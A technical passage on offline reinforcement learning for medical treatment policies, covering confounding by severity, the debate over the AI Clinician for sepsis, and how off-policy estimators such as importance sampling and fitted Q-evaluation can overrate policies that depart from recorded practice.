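More records would solve the problem of the five doses, but not the problem that arises when careful operators act on information that isn't recorded. Suppose a large insulin increase is worth +1 for the half of patients who tolerate it and −10 for the other half, whose blood sugar falls dangerously low. The nurses can tell the two groups apart by how much the patients have been eating, which nobody charts, and they give the large increase only to those who tolerate it. Every recorded use is then worth +1, however many there are, even though giving the increase to everyone would be worth −4.5 on average.

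Harm can also come too late to affect the value estimate much. Excess fluid can build up in the tissues and damage the organs later, but a record that ends once blood pressure has recovered includes only the benefit. Discounting has a similar effect. At $\gamma = 0.95$ per hour, a harm three days after the dose keeps only 2.5% of its weight.

The AI Clinician's 90-day reward avoids the simplest form of this problem, but its designers cut each patient's record after 20 steps and attached the final outcome there. Ji and colleagues found that patients in the fitted model therefore left intensive care too soon. Of the simulated patients who left and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors in their last four hours, compared with 4.9% in the records. Doctors wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge, so the model often left out the period when harm from heavy treatment might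 appear.

A reward that leaves out a hazard favours aggressive policies for a different reason. If a designer scores only blood pressure, a vasopressor dose that restores the pressure but damages the heart receives the maximum reward. The value estimate may then predict the return accurately, and better estimation would not help because the return omits the damage to the heart.

A policy can also be too aggressive because the learner has too few actions to choose from. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a learner that could decide only when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had identified patients who needed more care and had no other treatment to recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors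 to its options, the overuse disappeared.

### Withholding treatment from the sickest

In the same work, Gottesman and colleagues trained policies for giving fluids and vasopressors on records from 19,275 sepsis patients. These policies erred in the other direction, tending to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The records therefore contained poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and almost no outcomes for minimal treatment, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher.

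The same error led a policy to recommend vasopressors for stable patients. Here the usual action is the strongest one available, so the rare alternatives are weaker.

There is a second reason for passivity, and it would remain even if the records held plenty of untreated patients. *Confounding by severity* occurs when sicker patients are both more likely to get a treatment and more likely to die, and the analysis does not fully account for how sick they are. The treatment then appears to cause deaths that the illness caused. In this invented example, the learner assigns 1,000 patients to a single state, although the doctors can see that half of them are much sicker:

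| Patients | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 moderately ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| 500 severely ill | 160 of 400 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All 1,000, as the learner sees them | 165 of 500 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the treated patients were severely ill. A learner using only the combined figures in the last row would withhold treatment from everyone and predict a death rate of 20%. The actual rate would be 35%, compared with 22.5% if everyone were treated. Adding a million more patients from the same hospital would not change these percentages.

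In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) traced a bias against treatment to states that mix patients in this way. They regrouped the patients by the combinations of measurements most closely tied to treatment and outcome. Within a state, patients with and without septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure that fluids alone do not correct) then received much more similar vasopressor doses. Some mixing remained, and regrouping can use only what the hospital recorded. The resulting policy was still more passive than clinicians with vasopressors, recommending the highest doses less often, but it was more aggressive with fluids for patients in septic shock, choosing the largest volumes more often.

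Missing information can also push a policy toward heavier treatment of dying patients. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, by Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), the policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, whereas clinicians had given them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. A different algorithm and several changes to the training gave similar results. The researchers explain that families and doctors had often decided to stop extraordinary measures, and the data did not include those decisions. When doctors withdraw treatment from a dying patient, the record shows an untreated patient who died. If the record omits the reason, a learner can attribute the death to the lack of treatment.

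### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Critics have argued that the AI Clinician's errors favour both aggressive and passive treatment. A figure in the original paper compared the estimated values of several policies over 500 repetitions, and in most repetitions a policy that never gave any drug scored higher than the clinicians. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or with how its designers evaluated it.

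They then built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Its best policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30%, compared with 40% among the real patients. But the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. They also warned that the original system might give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, partly because a four-hour summary can hide a fall that a drug has already corrected.

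Their main explanation concerned *importance sampling*, which estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to recorded patients whose doctors acted as the policy would. If a policy would treat difficult cases differently from the doctors, those patients get almost no weight, so their deaths barely lower the policy's estimated value, although they still lower the doctors'.

The AI Clinician's designers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a small, unusually sick part of the data, and that one patient proves nothing. That patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests a reason not recorded in the data. They explained that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug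 policy by discarding everyone who received a drug, so the estimate describes only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors give.

That reply addresses the charge that the system had simply learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the value estimate is reliable. If the evaluation can rank a no-drug policy above doctors because it counts only healthy patients, another policy's high score may also depend on which patients the evaluation counts. The system's designers wrote that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors disagree, which are the cases where the policy would change a patient's care.

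They also said that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. As evidence, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer matched. In their later reconstruction, Ji and colleagues found 15 states where the figure was 1% or less. Their bypass patient supports Jeter and colleagues' warning about unnecessary vasopressors better than anything in the original critique.

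The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as blood pressure, so that the system could learn what the drugs do. The designers answered that survival is what matters to patients, and that improving blood pressure or urine output can reduce survival. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for lowering a patient's predicted risk of death, their policy moved closer to the clinicians', but 64.0% of the clinicians' decisions still counted as suboptimal under it, down from 69.9%. The policy also became less aggressive in some respects, with mean recommended fluid falling from 485 to 419 ml per four hours.

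The designers defended giving more vasopressor and less fluid by citing early trials that seemed to support it. Larger trials have been less encouraging. According to the trial protocol *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a large Scandinavian trial of restricted fluids found no reduction in deaths at 90 days. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026), a systematic review, reports that two adequately powered randomised trials of early vasopressors found no survival benefit. It attributes the conflicting results of observational studies largely to confounding by severity. These trials applied one strategy to everybody, so they do not rule out a benefit from doses chosen for each patient, but they show that hospital records can be a poor guide to these treatments even when people do the analysis.

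### Later safety assessments

Members of the original team later helped to check the AI Clinician against four hazards, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared its recommendations with the doctors' decisions at 984,269 recorded time points. Doctors had made hazardous decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times. It did better on three hazards, with no significant difference on the fourth, which was giving no fluid to patients who had low blood pressure and probably too little blood volume. When the researchers retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, the count fell to 18,929. In this case the penalty led to more treatment, as the new policy gave low doses of vasopressor more often.

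This is evidence that the AI Clinician's recommendations are not uniformly riskier than doctors' decisions, but it covers only four hazards. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate, for instance in patients near the end of life. The study also checked each recommendation in the situation that the doctors' treatment had produced, and did not estimate what would have happened to patients if the recommendation had been followed.

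The same study put the original policy's value at 99.5 and the clinicians' at 0. On the original scale from −100 to +100, and ignoring discounting, 99.5 means that about one patient in 400 dies, whereas 22.5% of patients in the original data died. A policy with 6% fewer hazardous decisions is unlikely to save nearly everyone.

The developers have also taken the system into British hospitals. *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary from the Health Research Authority, describes a plan to run it in "shadow mode" on patients' records, without showing the results to the doctors on duty. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023), the investigators completed that safety test using off-duty doctors and then planned a bedside study with 64 participants in four intensive care units, to begin in February 2023. The study excluded patients who were not to receive full treatment, which removes one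 group whose hidden treatment decisions can mislead a learner. But it mainly aimed to test whether the system could run in real time and whether doctors agreed with its doses, so even if it went as planned, it would not show whether following the system's advice saves lives. The entry, last updated in February 2023, lists the study's status as unknown and gives no results.

### How far "aggressive" is a fair shorthand

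The errors are likely to favour aggressive policies when operators usually hold back and the danger of doing more is rare and severe, as with a dose or machine setting close to a safety limit. When operators usually intervene strongly, as they do with the sickest patients, doing less is the rare and therefore uncertain choice, so the errors tend to favour passive policies. The same learner can make both errors in different states, so a policy whose average dose is close to the doctors' may still overtreat stable patients and undertreat critical ones.

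An action's rarity in a given state predicts overrating better than its strength does. The danger is greater if the action's harm is also rare and severe, because a few good outcomes are then weak evidence that the action is safe. Hidden severity can mislead a learner about common actions too, and the direction of the error depends on why operators acted as they did. Treatment will look harmful if they treated the patients who looked sickest, but better than it is if they gave strong treatment only to patients who could tolerate it or stopped treating those who were dying.

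In some datasets the error may have no stable direction. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians*, trained 81 models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of sepsis. Including the treatments patients received barely improved the predictions. This may reflect a weakness in the models, but if the treatments' measurable effects really do differ so little, small errors can decide which treatment gets the highest value. The choice can be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped their patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

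## Why does a separate off-policy evaluation often repeat the error?

A separate evaluation keeps the policy fixed, so it never takes a maximum over noisy estimates, and it can use records that the learner didn't see. Brandfonbrener and colleagues avoided much of the upward bias by using a fresh sample of robot data. But a dose that is missing from one sample of a hospital's records is usually missing from the next one too. An evaluator still has to assign that dose a value, and the methods differ mainly in how they get it.

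Suppose nurses always give patients in a certain state a standard dose, which has a true value of 6. A new policy gives the standard dose half the time and a much larger dose, with a true value of −10, the other half. Each episode consists of this one decision, so the policy's true value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. But no nurse has ever given the larger dose, so the records contain no evidence of its value.

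### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. In round $k$, it computes a target for every recorded transition from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[\hat{Q}_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

It then fits a new function $\hat{Q}_k$ that brings $\hat{Q}_k(s,a)$ as close as possible to these targets, measured by squared error, and repeats the process until the values settle. The estimate of the policy's value is the average Q-value over the $N$ recorded starting states, using the actions that the target policy would take there:

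$$\hat{V}_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|s_0^i)}\big[\hat{Q}(s_0^i,a)\big]$$

As in training, the next action $a'$ may not appear in the records, and errors in its extrapolated value spread to the value estimates for earlier decisions. In the dosing example, a network trained only on standard doses might estimate the larger one's value at 8. The overall estimate is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, instead of −2.

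Most target policies come from training that favoured actions to which a Q-function, fitted to records from the same operators, assigned high values. A second Q-function with a similar network and similar data is likely to extrapolate in the same direction, so it will often overestimate the values of the same actions. For a policy that somebody wrote without looking at the data, the extrapolated values could as easily be too low as too high.

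### Importance sampling and the effective sample size

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by using only returns that patients actually had. It compares how likely the target policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ were to make each recorded decision, and multiplies the ratios over the $T$ decisions of episode $i$:

$$\rho_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

If the new policy would have made a patient's whole series of decisions three times as often as the clinicians did, that patient counts three times. With $G_i$ for the patient's return, the ordinary and weighted estimates are

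$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \rho_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

The ordinary version is right on average if the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and the coverage is complete. Hospitals don't record these probabilities, so researchers usually estimate them, which can add bias. The weighted version has its own bias, but *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) found it more accurate in practice.

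Neither version can estimate the value of a dose that nobody gave. In the example, every recorded patient received the standard dose, which the new policy gives half as often, so each has a weight of 0.5. The ordinary estimate is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which implicitly values the larger dose at 0. That is a cautious guess if rewards are never negative, because 0 is then the worst possible value, but it is the best possible value if the only rewards are penalties for harm. The weighted estimate divides by the total weight and comes to 6, as if the larger dose were as good as the standard one.

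Even with full coverage, long episodes make the weights very uneven. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) describes a "curse of horizon", in which the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose a policy always recommends one particular dose, and clinicians choose it 80% of the time in every state. Over 48 hourly decisions, the chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is 0.8⁴⁸, or about 1 in 45,000. The 12,209 patients in Frost and Harris's insulin dataset would probably not include a single match, and if there were one, that patient's outcome alone would determine the estimate.

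A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted episodes that would carry about as much information as the reweighted data. With $\bar{w}_i$ for an episode's share of the total weight,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar{w}_i^2}$$

A hundred episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one episode has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it drops to about 4. With an effective sample that small, chance can easily hide harm, as it could in the earlier example of the five high doses.

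Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that researchers read too much into this number. For the same weights, the error can differ greatly depending on how much the returns vary. The number also doesn't apply directly to fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't use the weights.

### Doubly robust estimates, state weights and learned models

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a fitted Q-function and uses importance weights to correct its mistakes. If $\hat{V}(s)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions, and $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to decision $t$, the estimate is

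$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\hat{V}(s_0) + \sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\rho_{0:t}\big(r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The term in the inner brackets is the gap between what the Q-function predicted for a recorded decision and what followed it. If the Q-function is accurate, the gaps average zero and the uneven weights add little error. If it is inaccurate but the behaviour probabilities are right, the correction removes the bias. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to series of decisions. However, the gap can't be measured for a decision that nobody made. In the dosing example, the correction fixes any error in the value of the standard dose but leaves the value of the larger dose at 8, so the estimate is 7, the same as from fitted Q-evaluation.

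*Density-ratio* methods try to escape the curse of horizon. They don't multiply ratios over a whole episode. They estimate one ratio for each state and action, which compares how often the two policies would arrive there:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

Here $d$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in a state and action. Averaging $w(s,a) \times r$ over the records gives the expected reward per step, and dividing that by $1-\gamma$ gives the value. If the records never contain a state and action that the target policy would reach, the ratio's denominator is zero and the method cannot account for what happens there. The method also has to learn the ratios, usually with neural networks. Goli and colleagues say that these methods have done poorly on complex tasks where the two policies differ.

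The remaining approach is to run the policy in a learned model and average the returns. This avoids importance weights and bootstrapped Q-values, but the model still has to extrapolate the effect of the larger dose, and its errors compound over a long run.

The methods give the following estimates for the dosing policy, whose true value is −2:

| Method | Estimate | Value used for the larger dose |
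|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 7 | 8, extrapolated |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 6 | 6, the value of the standard dose |
| Doubly robust | 7 | 8, extrapolated |
| Density ratio, with weights scaled to average 1 | 6 | 6, the value of the standard dose |
| Learned model that predicts 8 | 7 | 8, extrapolated |

All the estimates are too high because the larger dose is worse than any of these guesses. If it were worth 20, they would all be too low. Agreement between several methods is weak evidence when they all fill the same gap in the records with guesses.

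### One sedation policy with two opposite results

Intensive care doctors sometimes use the sedative dexmedetomidine to try to prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that sets a dose every six hours, using data from 2,531 admissions to a hospital in Seoul. The reward is +1 at the end of the stay if the patient never develops delirium, and −1 for an occurrence of delirium. They trained the policy with conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the Q-values of rare actions, and evaluated it in two ways. They also evaluated a policy that chose doses at random.

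| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.390 | −0.475 |
| Clinicians | −0.051 | 0.283 |
| Random doses | 0.137 | −0.111 |

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a much higher value for the new policy than for the clinicians' policy, while weighted importance sampling estimates a much lower one. The paper's abstract reports only the fitted Q-evaluation result.

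The weighted estimate of −0.475 is nearly worthless as evidence that the new policy is harmful. Its effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −3.197 to 1.222. The researchers had divided the data into five test sets, and the new policy scored higher than the clinicians on four of them under the same method. One of those four estimates was 1.086, although the highest possible return for any patient is 1.

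There are good reasons to doubt the fitted estimate, even though its interval, from 0.361 to 0.420, is much narrower. Fitted Q-evaluation also ranks random doses above the clinicians, and its estimate for the clinicians does not match their recorded returns. When the target and behaviour policies are the same, every importance weight is 1, so the weighted estimate should equal the average recorded return. For the clinicians, that average was 0.283, and it ranged only from 0.270 to 0.292 across the five test sets. Fitted Q-evaluation put their value at −0.051 overall, with estimates ranging from −0.570 to 0.436.

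The reported advantage of the new policy is 0.390 + 0.051 = 0.441, but it falls to 0.107 when measured against the clinicians' recorded return. About three quarters of the reported advantage therefore comes from fitted Q-evaluation underrating the clinicians. It might have underrated the new policy by as much, in which case the original gap would be about right, but the records are not enough to tell whether it did.

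The narrow interval offers little reassurance. Lee and colleagues computed it by *statistical bootstrapping*, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data and is unrelated to bootstrapped Q-values. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) say that enough data and enough coverage guarantee correct intervals of this kind, but that practical problems often don't meet these conditions. For example, if no patient in the data received a certain dose, none of the resamples will contain it.

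A tiny effective sample size does not by itself make the fitted estimate unreliable. The Seoul admissions lasted about 17 decisions on average. A policy that had an independent 70% chance of agreeing with the clinicians on each decision would match only about six of the 2,531 admissions from start to finish. Importance sampling would then have almost no usable data, although the records might hold plenty of examples of each individual decision. The main advantage of fitted Q-evaluation is that it can combine such examples. Here, though, the new policy differed greatly from the clinicians' usual practice. For the patients who became delirious, it recommended a mean dose of 0.117 micrograms per kilogram per hour, half the 0.236 that they had received.

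Lee and colleagues also tested the policy on 274 admissions to a hospital in Salzburg. Both methods ranked it above the clinicians, which the researchers count as support. But the effective sample size was 8, and the interval for the weighted estimate ran from 0.005 to 2.667, with the upper end again above the highest possible return. The researchers acknowledge that samples this small cannot establish a benefit, and call for further evaluation before any prospective study.

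### How much data an accurate estimate can need

The coverage condition behind all these estimators can be written as

$$\pi(a|s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a|s) > 0$$

If the condition fails, even unlimited records can't determine the policy's value unless a further assumption links the missing actions to the recorded ones. If it holds, an accurate estimate is possible in principle, but it may require more records than anyone could collect. For example, the condition holds if clinicians choose a dose once in a million decisions, but it would typically take millions of recorded decisions to observe that dose even a few times.

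Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of ratios that hampers importance sampling, but its errors can also multiply from one decision to the next. Suppose the Q-function is the dose times a fitted number $\theta$. The records contain only doses of 1 unit, and the target policy always gives 2 units. The regression target for a recorded dose is then $r + 0.95 \times 2\theta$, so each round of fitting multiplies any error in $\theta$ by 1.9. After ten rounds, the error is 613 times its original size. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting this growth would take about 376,000 times as many records.

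The error arises here because the policy's dose lies outside the data, but evaluation can remain difficult under much better conditions. In *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020), Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade assumed that the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the data cover all those features well. They proved that even then, for some problems, every method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon to estimate a given policy's value with any useful accuracy.

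This is a worst-case result, so a particular hospital's dosing problem may be easier. Evaluation can still work if the data come from behaviour close to the target policy, or if the evaluator makes stronger assumptions about the form of the Q-function. But if the policy departs sharply from past practice, the data won't be close to it, and records alone cannot confirm the stronger assumptions.

### Benchmarks with known answers

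Researchers can check an estimator by computing its estimate without the simulator, then running the policy in the simulator to measure the true value. Voloshin and colleagues did this for 33 estimators in eight small environments, from grid mazes to an Atari racing game, and ran each target policy 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. The most successful one, which combines doubly robust estimation with fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in 30.0% of the test conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 23.7%, and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%. A larger difference between the target and behaviour policies made every method less accurate.

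*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the data in those tests fully covered the target policies. Its benchmark used harder control tasks and varied the coverage. In one half, the data came from learners that explored widely in training, and the target policies had learned from the same data. In the other half, the data came from sources such as human demonstrations, random movement and policies that explored little, and most of the target policies had learned separately. This second half is closer to the situation in a hospital or a factory. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation, was 0.69 in the first half and 0.25 in the second.

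Fu and colleagues also looked at how the two strongest methods failed in the first half. On the tasks where each did badly, the learned model gave all the policies similar values, while fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated the poor policies. Overestimating poor policies is the worse failure for a safety check, because similar estimates give no reason to prefer a bad policy. Paine and colleagues had seen the same failure on the simulated humanoid a year earlier.

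Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *NeoRL*, examined how much harm such errors do when someone has to choose a policy. They argued that earlier benchmarks were too easy because real operators rarely experiment, so they used data from cautious, nearly deterministic policies on 52 tasks, including industrial control, stock trading and building energy management. They trained seven learning algorithms with many settings each, picked one policy per algorithm, and ranked these policies alongside a random policy and two versions of the existing policy, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

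| | Picked by measured return | Picked by fitted Q-evaluation | Picked by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of the recorded actions | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Existing policy, without its random variation | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |

Conservative Q-learning had produced good policies, and with perfect selection it was clearly the best algorithm. When either estimator chose the policies, its average rank fell below those of plain imitation and the policy already in use, so an operator who followed the whole procedure would on average have done better by keeping the existing policy. Qin and colleagues used separate test data for the selection, collected by another policy of similar skill, so reusing the training data did not cause the failure. Some very bad policies received high estimates, while others received low ones.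 The estimators also failed in some cases where the policies' true returns were far apart.

### Accurate on imitators, wrong about a random policy

Robot-arm tests published by Deng and colleagues in October 2026 show that fitted Q-evaluation can now work well under favourable conditions. On the longest simulated tasks, it easily beat the video models with the help of a pretrained vision network. Its error on those tasks was 5.63% with the pretrained network and 32.09% with a network trained from scratch.

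The target policies in that comparison had learned by copying human demonstrations that were also in the evaluation data, so their actions were mostly ones on which the Q-function had been trained. The researchers then added a policy that moved the arm at random and never completed a task, so its true value was zero. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its value at between 0.18 and 0.25 on one group of tasks and between 0.36 and 0.55 on two others, which was as high as the estimates for the trained policies, or higher. With the discount factor of 0.99, a policy that succeeded every time in about 60 steps would have a true value of 0.55. Adding the random policy reduced the correlation between estimated and true values in the first group from 0.93 to 0.54.

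The random policy's actions were unlike anything in the data, and the network's value estimates for them happened to be high, even though nobody had trained the policy to exploit errors in a Q-function. These estimates also varied from task to task, as one would expect from unconstrained extrapolation.

The estimates were also too high when the data contained few failures, because the Q-function had little evidence of what failure looks like, as with Fujimoto and colleagues' expert data. The main dataset combined 50 human demonstrations per task, nearly all of them successful, with 25 attempts by half-trained policies. Without those attempts, the error rose from 5.63% to 30.85% on the longest tasks and from 2.34% to 23.07% on another group. The video models had the same weakness, with errors above 100% on several groups of tasks. Records from skilled operators are the most common kind in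 practice, so this problem is probably widespread.

Off-policy evaluation can also underestimate a policy's value. On a benchmark in which a robot has to complete five tasks in a row, the true average was 4.32 tasks, and fitted Q-evaluation estimated 3.61. The data contained fewer examples of situations that arise late in the sequence, and the underestimate grew with each task. The video models' estimates were far worse, at between 1.04 and 1.59 tasks. On a real robot arm, the average error was 7.5% for fitted Q-evaluation and 10.3% for the best video model, but the second figure was too uncertain to show which method was more accurate.

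### How often estimators approve a worse policy

When deciding whether to deploy a policy, the size of the evaluation error matters less than whether it changes the decision. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, counted wrong decisions in a simulated film recommender built from about a million real ratings. The existing policy could recommend 800 films, and the new policies could also recommend 200 that it had never shown. They trained 210 new policies with an ordinary learner and 210 with a conservative one. They then estimated each new policy's value from 50,000 fresh records of the existing policy, and approved those with estimates higher than the existing policy's average reward.

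The paper's labels for the two kinds of mistake need some care. Its null hypothesis is that the new policy is only as good as the old one. By the usual convention, a Type I error would then be the approval of a policy that is no better, and a Type II error the rejection of a better one. The paper's discussion mostly uses the terms the other way round, with Type II for approving unsafe policies, although one sentence about the doubly robust method mixes the two. Read that way, the results are as follows, with the ordinary learner's figure first and the conservative learner's second:

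| Estimator | Unsafe policies approved | Safe policies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 100%, 100% | 0%, 3.7% |
| Doubly robust | 72.3%, 46.8% | 18.9%, 20.9% |
| Importance sampling | 9.6%, 31.9% | 78.0%, 41.7% |

The *direct method* averages the rewards that a fitted model predicts for the policy's choices. It is equivalent to fitted Q-evaluation when each episode has only one decision, as here, so neither bootstrapping nor long horizons can explain the 100%. The learners had trained their policies on predictions from a reward model. Where the existing policy was good, the ordinary model rated the 200 new films about as highly as the familiar ones, although the new films were worse. An evaluation that relies on similar predictions gives a high score to any policy that chooses the films they rate highly.

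Doubly robust estimation corrected the predictions for films that the existing policy had shown, but not for new films, and it still approved about half to three quarters of the unsafe policies. Importance sampling approved far fewer, but it also rejected 78% of the ordinary learner's safe policies. It gives new films a value of 0, and no reward in this problem is below 0, so it penalises any policy that recommends them. If the reward only counted harm, a value of 0 would favour the new films instead.

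The exact percentages are specific to this simulation, where a fifth of the films were new. Evaluation should work better for a dosing policy that seldom leaves the recorded range. But the direct method also approved every unsafe policy from the conservative learner, so caution in training does not guarantee a sound evaluation.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Developers usually train dozens of policies with different algorithms, settings and random seeds, estimate the value of each, and keep the one with the highest estimate. This reintroduces the maximum over estimated values that off-policy evaluation was supposed to remove, but over policies instead of actions.

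If each estimate $\hat{V}_j$ is right on average for its own policy, the highest of them is still too high on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat{V}_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_j V_j$$

If the candidates are all equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning estimate is about $1.5\sigma$ too high with 10 candidates and $2.5\sigma$ too high with 100. Estimates from the same records usually share part of their error, which reduces this extra bias, but the shared part remains in every estimate.

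Unequal errors do more harm, because they affect which policy the developer chooses. Suppose one cautious policy has a true value of 10, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 1 because the records cover it well. Ten aggressive policies each have a true value of 8, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of those ten estimates will average about 15.7, so the developer will usually deploy an aggressive policy, which is worse than the cautious one, and expect it to score nearly twice its true value. Training more candidates makes this worse, unless they are better policies or the records cover them well.

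In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura argue that using these estimators to search a large space of settings for the best one can do harm. The usual error bars don't account for this search, because nearly all methods for computing confidence intervals for off-policy estimates assume that the target policy was known in advance, according to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a 95% interval is valid for a policy fixed beforehand, it will contain the true value less than 95% of the time for a policy selected by searching over the same records.

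Developers can remove this part of the bias by using one set of records to choose a policy and another to estimate its value. For the sedation policy, Lee and colleagues used 70% of the patients in each round for training, 10% to pick the best version and 20% for the reported estimates. Their fitted Q-evaluation still ranked random dosing above the clinicians' dosing.

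## Which checks on recorded data can warn that a value is too high?

An evaluator who has only recorded data can't measure a policy's true value, but can look for signs that an estimate is too high. The simplest sign is a predicted return higher than any policy could achieve. Others are a policy that differs greatly from recorded practice, conflicting estimates of its value, and an estimate that falls sharply under slightly less favourable assumptions. Each sign detects only some errors.

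### Values that no policy could earn

If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an episode has $T$ decisions, the return $G$ must satisfy

$$r_{\min}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; G \;\le\; r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, suggest these limits for cases where nothing more specific is known about the problem. In the insulin example, the reward is at most 1 per hour for 48 hours and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the upper limit is 18.3 and a Q-value of 25 must be wrong. Knowing more about the patient can lower the limit. If glucose is so high that it can't return to range for three hours, the first three rewards are 0 at best, and the limit falls to 15.4.

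Impossible values do occur in practice, as they did for the sedation policy. In a sepsis experiment, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) ran each estimator from five random starting points and discarded any result outside the possible range of 0 to 1 (*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*). They attribute those results to poor optimisation. Discarding them makes the median more believable, but the remaining estimates come from the same procedure, so a reader would also want to know how many runs failed.

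This check misses every wrong estimate that stays inside the limits. The AI Clinician's estimated value of 99.5 was below the maximum of 100, although it implied that almost nobody would die. Another easy test is to run the estimator on the recorded operators, whose average return is known. That test exposed the error in the sedation study, but an estimator can pass it and still be wrong about actions that the operators never took.

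### How far the policy strays from the records

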